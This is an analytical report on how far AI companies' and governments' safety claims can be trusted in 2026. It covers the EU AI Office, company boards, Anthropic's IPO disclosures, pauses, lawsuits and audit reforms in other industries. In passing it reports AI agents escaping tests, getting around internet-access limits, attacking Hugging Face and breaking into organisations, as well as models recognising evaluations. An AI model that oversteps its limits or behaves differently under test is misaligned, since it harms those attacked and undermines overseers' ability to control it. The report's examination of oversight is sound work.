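The European Union has gone furthest in turning requests into legal duties. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

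The 2026 dispute over Mythos offers little evidence of how the office will use these powers. Anthropic at first denied European regulators access to the model, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. In late May it offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that, after months of negotiation complicated by American restrictions, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September but would not get Mythos 5.1.

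ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and most of these negotiations took place before August. But the dispute points to a possible weakness in the AI Act. Its duties mainly concern models on the European market, so a developer that shares its most dangerous model only with selected American partners may have few duties to the office. Europeans could still suffer if that model escaped from a test or if someone stole it.

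Four months is also a short time to open an investigation, reach a finding and make a company act on it. When the AI Office does issue an order, it will have to state what is wrong and what the developer must do. Outsiders could then compare the company's later conduct with a dated demand, which they have seldom been able to do with voluntary testing.

### Boards inside the companies

A company's board can see far more than a government institute can, and it can act before the company releases a model. In 2024, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee with the power to delay a release until the company has addressed the committee's safety concerns. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request such delays. He declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release or required changes, because its proceedings are confidential.

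Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their main power is to choose members of its board. In 2025, they appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. An appointment may affect many later decisions, but its effect on any one of them is very hard to trace.

Clear public cases of either body delaying or changing a release are hard to find. Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 would be a good example if the trustees pressed for it, but the chief executive announced it and may have decided on it without them. Knowing what the trustees advised about dropping the pledge to pause would be just as informative.

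Formal power may also fail when a board tries to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of those directors were leaving the board. The episode suggests that a board would struggle to block a dangerous model against the wishes of the company's employees and investors, though it didn't test this directly, because the directors hadn't cited a specific safety decision as their reason. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which would have left it no chance to delay the release.

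### The traces that prevention should leave

Defenders of these bodies can reply that successful prevention is almost invisible, because when a company repairs a flaw before release, there is no harm to report. Publishing details of the flaw could help attackers, and companies might stop sharing models with an institute that embarrassed them. A board may even be most effective when it never has to intervene, because staff who expect a refusal will fix the problem before the board meets.

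This is a good reason not to treat silence as failure. But the work of preventing harm should leave records, even though the harm never happens. An institute that finds a flaw has a dated report, the company has a record of the repair, and a second test can show whether the attack still works. The institute could publish yearly totals from these records without describing any attack. OpenAI published its account of its work with CAISI and AISI within weeks of GPT-5's release, so a company can evidently publish some details without waiting years.

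An institute could also measure its own effect. It might list 20 kinds of dangerous request, choose 10 at random to test before release, and give the company those results. Some months later, a separate team would measure how long it takes to jailbreak the model for each of the 20. If the institute's testing helped, the model should take longer to jailbreak for the 10 kinds it tested than for the other 10. A fix for one kind of request might also protect against others, so the comparison would probably understate the benefit. The institute would still have to test for all of the gravest dangers, so it could use this method only for lesser ones.

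A board could publish how many releases it reviewed and how many it approved unchanged, sent back for more work, or delayed. If each of 20 releases had a 10% chance of needing a change, a careful board would have only a 12% chance of approving all 20 unchanged. Such a record would be a mild warning sign, unless staff had already made changes in anticipation of the review. An outside reviewer could check for this by reading the minutes and earlier drafts of the safety case in confidence.

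## How do money and politics shape safety claims and their timing?

Companies and governments choose most of what they tell the public about safety, and when. An AI company gains if customers think its models are safe, investors expect fast growth and lawmakers consider it responsible. A government gains if voters think it has the technology under control. These incentives don't make a claim false, since a company can believe its model is safe and also profit from saying so. But they help predict which claims will appear and when, and therefore which need the most checking.

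Critics often point to the timing of safety claims. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the public. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, which argued that the world should keep the option of slowing or pausing AI development. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* and Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* both drew attention to this sequence.

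Coincidences like this are common. If a company publishes 24 notable safety statements a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls within three days of any given event is about 37%. If the year contains five funding rounds, listings or important votes, the chance of at least one coincidence is about 90%. In the last week of September 2026 alone, OpenAI shelved a model, Reuters described Anthropic's draft prospectus, and six technology companies signed a safety accord at the White House, so almost anything that happened that week came just before another important event.

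Some patterns would be better evidence that incentives shape what a company says:

- It tells different audiences different things about the same risk.
- It makes safety claims more often before funding rounds, listings or votes than at other times.
- It drops a claim or promise once keeping it begins to cost money.

Testing for clusters would require counting all of a company's safety statements over several years, including those from quiet weeks, which critics usually leave out. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause fits the last pattern fairly well, although the company also gave safety reasons for it. Comparing what a company tells different audiences is easier, now that Anthropic has had to describe itself to investors.

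### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At the opening price of $111.50, the company was worth about $2 trillion.

Anthropic told these investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Reuters had reported the same warning in September after seeing a draft of the filing (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, an Anthropic investor, then said on television that "people are just reacting to a draft" (The Business Times, *Safer AI through more powerful models?*). But the public version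 kept the warning. Its risk section grew from about 80 pages to 93, but fell from 31% to 28% of the document. The risk section in the filing of SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that listed in June, was about 38 pages.

The length of a risk section is a poor measure of candour. American law makes a company liable for leaving important risks out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have good reason to list everything they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. Anthropic's 93 pages also cover risks such as losing key staff and local opposition to data centres. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from a close reading that the company mentioned extinction only briefly, described problems of controlling AI as fairly ordinary, and played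 down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety.

Anthropic presents safety more simply to customers than to investors. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei argued that safety helps sales because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. Anthropic repeated in the prospectus that it expected the market to reward safe systems, but it also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Slower gains would matter because more than 80% of its revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. These statements can all be true, since a customer may pay more for a reliable model this year and still switch to a more capable one next year.

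Anthropic also told investors things that a customer would want to know. It said that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists both among the main risks. Anthropic also wrote that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

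Anthropic has been consistent on at least one important point, though. It told investors, much as it had told readers of its risk reports, that its models' ability to recognise tests is a "significant limitation" on its safety assessments. It was less open about safety spending. The prospectus gives no figure, so Wang and Soni had to rely on an earlier disclosure that about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work in one sample week in July.

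### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, between the draft prospectus and the public one, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it called its most powerful model yet. METR was examining the company's internal data at the time, and later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

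The release of Opus 5.5 doesn't prove hypocrisy. Anthropic had probably finished most of the work on the model before the essay appeared, and Amodei had asked for a slowdown across the industry, which a company can support without slowing down alone. Anthropic committed by itself to only one of the essay's three proposals, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. According to thezvi, it told investors that the other two would work only if other companies joined in. A conditional offer costs nothing until competitors accept it, so it is weak evidence of how much profit Anthropic would give up.

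The two documents differ more on AI that improves AI. In his essay for the public, Amodei wrote that this process could outrun people's ability to control it and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", as Scripps News reported. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus for investors, the same process is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Of all the comparisons between audiences, this is the best evidence that Anthropic changes its emphasis to suit the reader.

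In an unconditional promise on the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as necessary and not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later, Anthropic announced its training delay of at least six weeks.

The delay could be expensive. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second. If a six-week delay set growth at that rate back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower, or roughly $2.7 billion less in a quarter of that size. That estimate is probably too high, because growth has been slowing and customers can keep buying existing models. The timing made the delay easier to afford, because Anthropic already had the money from the listing and investors had set the share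 price without knowing about the delay.

Outside shareholders can't force Anthropic to hurry, since its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes. But the founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The founders therefore have reasons to keep revenue growing.

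### What the pauses cost

A pause gives outsiders evidence of a company's concern for safety only if a company without that concern would have carried on. Suppose a pause costs $500 million and lowers the chance of an accident by ten percentage points. If the accident would cost the company $10 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, the pause saves $1 billion on average, so a company that cared only about profit would pause too. If the pause cost $3 billion, only a company with a reason besides profit would pause.

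Most of the actions companies took in 2026 followed accidents, so they are hard to interpret. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, the Press Trust of India reported a broader pause after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Days later, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

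| Action | Visible cost | Reason to do it without caring about safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops some training in August | Two weeks of that training, and a later start for its largest run | Its agents had just attacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No new flagship in October | Another escape could bring more lawsuits |
| Anthropic halts tests and some training | Several weeks of that training | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests |
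| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Military contractors may not use Claude | The refusal may attract other customers and staff |
| Anthropic delays training in November | At least six weeks | Lawmakers and courts were watching the industry closely |

Shelving a nearly finished model looks like OpenAI's most convincing action, since the company had already paid to build it. But OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December, which limited the loss. Anthropic's halt to outside testing is an odd signal because it lowered the risk that a test would harm somebody, but outsiders also learned less about the models during the halt.

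The dispute with the Pentagon hurt Anthropic before any accident had occurred. *AI, at a Crossroads*, by edgyoptimist, reports that Amodei refused to let the Defense Department use Claude without limits for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and banned military contractors from using Claude. Anthropic evidently survived this, as its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier. The refusal is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will turn down some profitable uses of its models, but not much evidence of how safe the models are.

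OpenAI also gave safety as the reason for a financial decision. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment" to do so and said that the company had a lot to do on safety (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). Taken alone, this looks like a large sacrifice.

However, OpenAI had already been leaning towards a 2027 IPO for other reasons. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* reports that in June Altman's advisers were worried about volatile markets and SpaceX's falling share price, and that he would not accept a valuation below $1 trillion. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it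 had expected.

Altman had given a similar explanation before September. In June he told staff that progress towards self-improving AI might be a good reason to stay private for a while (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*). He may well have meant it. But if OpenAI would have waited until 2027 anyway, it gave up nothing by waiting for safety's sake.

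### Are warnings a form of advertising?

Some critics think companies warn about powerful AI because the warnings help them. Michael Hiltzik, who wrote *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), has argued that fears of an AI apocalypse distract people from present harms, and that the industry's promoters want this. President Trump has called the dangers a "hoax". Others accuse Amodei of wanting to slow AI down and shut out competitors, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. These versions of the charge lead to different predictions.

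Warnings about AI make the product sound more powerful, as they would if they were advertising. Anthropic also presents itself as the responsible company in a dangerous field. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* suggests that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways the company's main selling point. Earlier, in February 2019, OpenAI drew a lot of attention when it withheld its language model GPT-2 because of the danger of misuse. It released the full model that November. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the decision to withhold it. He also co-wrote *When AI builds itself*.

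But thezvi found that Anthropic had played down fears about AI to investors. If fear sold shares, the company should have emphasised it. Deeter, who stood to gain from a successful listing, tried to calm people. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that ordinary investors had every reason to question whether a company with misbehaving models could keep growing. Fear seems an awkward way to raise money, though it may still help recruit staff or impress politicians.

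Advertising also can't explain why people with little to gain say the same things. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested. Advertising can't explain the accidents either. Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Hiltzik's claim about distraction is harder to test, because nobody knows how much attention present harms would otherwise have received. Eight states have since sued OpenAI over harm to teenagers and over its escaped agents in the same round of lawsuits. In that instance, concern about one danger didn't displace concern about the other.

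The last version of the charge is that companies want rules that hurt competitors, and they have a plausible motive. Models that anyone can download now trail closed ones by only about four months, and Yeni Şafak notes that one Chinese rival charges half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Strict safety rules could burden such rivals more than Anthropic. Amodei has also campaigned for limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would slow Chinese developers whether or not the limits made AI safer.

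The rules that companies have accepted fit this theory less well. California's SB 53 applies mainly to large developers, so it spares small competitors. A requirement to let outsiders inspect unreleased models would most burden the companies with the most advanced models. A better test would be whether Anthropic or OpenAI supports a rule that would burden it more than its rivals. Even proof of a selfish motive would not settle whether the danger is real.

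### The White House accord

On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the White House accord. They promised internal controls and a board committee on safety. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes further pledges to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it.

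A company could apparently keep the accord's promise about outside evaluators with only four days of testing, whatever the evaluators found. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, but got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

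The accord also gives evaluators no power to stop a release. Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology described the general problem in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). She said outside testers can find faults but can't change what companies do unless somebody also requires the companies to fix those faults.

Trump announced the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly escaped from tests. He had an obvious reason to show that he was acting, and had said he would not slow the industry down. The escapes alone would explain the timing, so the election adds little to the explanation. The accord's content is more informative than its timing, because it let the White House act on safety without regulating anyone. If the accord reduced pressure for a law, the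 effect should be visible in Congress. If lawmakers cite it when they vote against binding rules, critics will be able to argue that it reassured people instead of protecting them.

### Lobbying and new names

OpenAI has called for AI regulation but opposed specific bills. In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that he would support a government agency to license the most powerful models. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. It then lobbied against SB 53, the weaker law that California passed in 2025. In August 2026, it asked the state to go further than that law.

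OpenAI may have a good reason to prefer national rules, since one law is easier to follow than fifty. But a company that supports rules that are far from passing and opposes those about to pass would sound responsible while avoiding most of the burden. OpenAI's change of position in 2026 came after the Hugging Face attack, which could have changed minds inside the company or just made opposition look bad. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI has since backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require AI companies to admit outside evaluators. Supporting a specific bill is better evidence of sincerity than calling for regulation in general, because outsiders can later check whether OpenAI's lobbyists tried to weaken it.

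Anthropic has taken some positions that could cost it money. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, even though the ban would have spared his own company from state laws.

Governments adjust their language too. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. That June, the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that earlier governments had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

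The new names are clear evidence that politics affects how officials describe this work, but they are a poor guide to the work itself. A month after its renaming, the American centre found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The British institute kept looking for jailbreaks and began publishing more alarming results. The change probably mattered most for subjects the institutes stopped covering, such as bias, because problems go unreported when nobody tests for them.

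### Do lawsuits make claims truer?

In October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. According to Arab News, they allege that OpenAI misled people into believing ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company weakened safety for profit. The states also say ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and has encouraged suicide. According to TheWrap, they want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. Arkansas also wants to restrict tests of advanced AI and work on self-improving models until more safeguards are in place.

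OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and that outside experts review its policies and the chatbot's behaviour. It also said its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July attack, and that it would rather work with states on industry-wide rules than on rules for one company. The allegations may all concern events before August, when ChatGPT for Teens appeared. That could affect what a court orders OpenAI to do now, but it would not excuse a false statement from 2025.

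To prove deception, the states will need to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did or knew at the time. Showing that ChatGPT was dangerous will not be enough. The states may have political incentives too, since all eight elect their attorneys general and they sued within weeks of an election. That is a reason to check their allegations carefully, as with the companies' claims, but not to reject them.

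An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was also investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. A group of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, claiming that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

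Liability can make statements more accurate. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle a case with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Facebook had told investors that somebody might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that somebody had. Since then, companies have had a good reason not to present past events as mere possibilities. Anthropic's prospectus mentions a real case from September 2025, in which hackers backed by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations.

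But a lawyer can also make a claim legally safe by removing its content. The statement that AI "could" pose existential risks is true whether the chance is one in a million or one in three. Ratings such as "very low" in Anthropic's risk reports are more informative but easier to prove wrong, as the company's correction over the missing weapons filters showed. OpenAI took a similar risk in 2025 when it announced that poor responses to users in distress had fallen by 65% to 80%. A company afraid of lawsuits might replace such figures with a promise to take safety seriously. It might even avoid measuring a danger, because a court can demand the results.

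Comparing OpenAI's system cards and announcements from before and after October 2026 would provide some evidence of whether liability makes its claims truer or vaguer. Truer claims should come with more figures, baselines and admitted failures, while vaguer ones would replace figures like "99%" with phrases like "industry-leading".

The size of the penalty also matters, because a large one can lead a company to change its product as well as its advertising. Hiltzik recalls that Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 to settle the FTC's charges over the privacy of people using Apple's browser, then a record for such a case but a small sum for Google. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger protections for children to settle claims by nearly every state.

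Lawsuits can do much less about the largest dangers. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident might cause more damage than the company could insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so one worth $2 trillion would lose about as much by causing $3 trillion of damage as by causing $30 trillion.

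## What makes safety reports truthful in other industries, and does AI auditing share it?

A lawsuit over a false safety claim usually comes after somebody has relied on the claim. An audit can catch the falsehood earlier, which is why AI companies, lawmakers and many critics want more outside auditing of AI. Older industries have tried outside audits for decades. In studies of chemical companies, Indian factories and Californian workplaces, researchers were also able to compare how much harm occurred with and without a safety programme or an outside check. Nobody has yet managed such a comparison for AI.

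### A promise that nobody checked

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to join. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to reduce its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

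King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities reported to the U.S. government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

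Companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to be members. In one analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, found no significant effect of membership. However, it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Neither analysis suggested that membership helped. At the time of the study, the association had never expelled a company for ignoring the codes.

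The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period. A typical member could therefore have truthfully announced a large reduction and credited Responsible Care, even though companies outside the programme were doing at least as well. King and Lenox did find that the industry improved faster after the programme began, but members improved at the same rate as before. The programme may have led non-members to improve by drawing attention to them.

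It is hard to know how members would have behaved without the programme. If companies join because they find pollution difficult to reduce, a simple comparison will make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. In an example from their earlier draft, Dow Chemical might join because of local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, which would give it no direct reason to clean up one in Louisiana.

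With this method, and data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the difference equalled nearly four years of reductions. The earlier draft, which used fewer plants and a different measure, reported no average effect in most of its analyses and an increase of 7% to 9% in some. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither draft reported that membership reduced pollution on average.

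AI companies' safety frameworks are much like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, since each company sets its own thresholds and largely judges its own progress. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that the chemical industry made independent certification compulsory under its programme in 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that they discipline members with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

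### Auditors who reported what factories wanted

Outside auditors aren't enough by themselves to make reports truthful. For example, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have an audit every year since 1996. The factories in one study of these audits chose and paid private auditors. The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a fresh certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one would have cost most of them about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

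In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants. Chance put about half the plants under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
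3. A second team measured the pollution again for a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The second team also visited some plants under the old system, where it found a lot of false reporting. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59% of the second team's readings were over it. Auditors seemed to favour numbers just under the limit. Nearly three quarters of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the second team's. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

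Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. The reform therefore worked by making lying riskier and less profitable, and didn't depend on finding more honest people. If an auditor invented ten readings, there was an 89% chance that the second team would recheck at least one.

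Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The reform didn't end false reporting. Auditors put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% for the second team.

The lower pollution also depended on the regulator acting on the reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once. It reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which probably explains why those plants cut pollution the most. More accurate reports might have changed little if the plants had known nobody would act on them.

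### Inspections chosen by chance

Government inspectors often visit the workplaces they think are most dangerous, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others could make inspections look harmful. California avoided this problem by inspecting some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

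Levine (2012) told a US House committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales. The larger fall in costs suggests that inspections prevented some serious injuries, although underreporting by employers could in principle explain some of the fall in the injury count. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, and hiding them would have reduced costs by a smaller percentage than the count.

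### Four questions about an auditor

These results suggest asking who chooses the auditor, who pays, who may publish the findings, and who checks the auditor's work. The Gujarat reform changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once. None of the four studies tested the effect of publication, but King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because American law made chemical plants disclose their emissions. They noted that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

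Publication may matter even more in AI. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a factory. An AI evaluator can often report only to the company and the public, so a company that can block publication may be the only one told of a problem.

Most outside testing of AI resembles Gujarat's old system, because the company picks the evaluator and controls its access. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, according to KPBS. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said companies have "all the bargaining power". *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as piloting "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures", not as auditing in the full sense. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's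 pilot sabotage report, its non-public evidence consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, all of which Anthropic had to agree to provide.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. CNA reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models are built.

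UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and don't need permission. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, where six of its researchers get employee-level access. If Anthropic removes something from a METR report, METR may tell the public what kind of information it was and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

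These terms are a large improvement on ordinary testing, but they didn't immediately apply to everything METR published. Five days after the announcement, METR released the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic could have vetoed. In November, Anthropic removed from METR's assessment of its research estimates of how quickly training methods are improving. The three kinds of information that CNA listed don't obviously cover them. METR had started that project well before October, so older terms may have applied. If the new terms applied, they permit broader removals than their wording suggests.

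METR says it accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it computing credits and access to their models. It also reported raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it can afford to forgo fees. But it could still lose access to the models. Anthropic chose METR and granted access voluntarily, whereas a plant in Gujarat's reformed system could not dismiss its auditor.

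Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose its inspectors. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," while large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners.

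Some experts doubt that evaluators should work inside companies. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo of the University of Cambridge, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argued that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he also thought auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff would find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called this arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

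The Gujarat experiment is somewhat reassuring because it showed that auditors' honesty responds to incentives. But its auditors spent only about a day at a plant in each of three seasons, so it provides little evidence about auditors who work beside a company's staff for months. Rotating the team would limit friendships with staff, but new members would need time to learn how the company works.

### Audits by law or by agreement

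NPR reported in the autumn that no law required outside evaluation of AI models, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. But Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028, and California has chosen a registry of auditors. Gujarat's old system should make lawmakers cautious about relying on either measure alone, because it had both compulsory annual audits and certified auditors. How well the American measures work will depend on whether companies can shop for a lenient auditor and whether anyone repeats some of the auditor's tests.

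At the national level, the FRONTIER Act would require companies to admit outside evaluators. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed modelling such a body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Elon Musk suggested that rival companies test each other's models. Rivals would have the skills and a motive to find faults, but they would learn each other's secrets, and each might go easy on the others in the hope that they would do the same.

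An industry body could copy most of the Gujarat reform by having companies pay into a common fund and assigning evaluators at random. But the body could end up like the chemical association, whose board consisted of chemical executives. King and Lenox point out that competition law often limits how far companies in an industry can punish each other.

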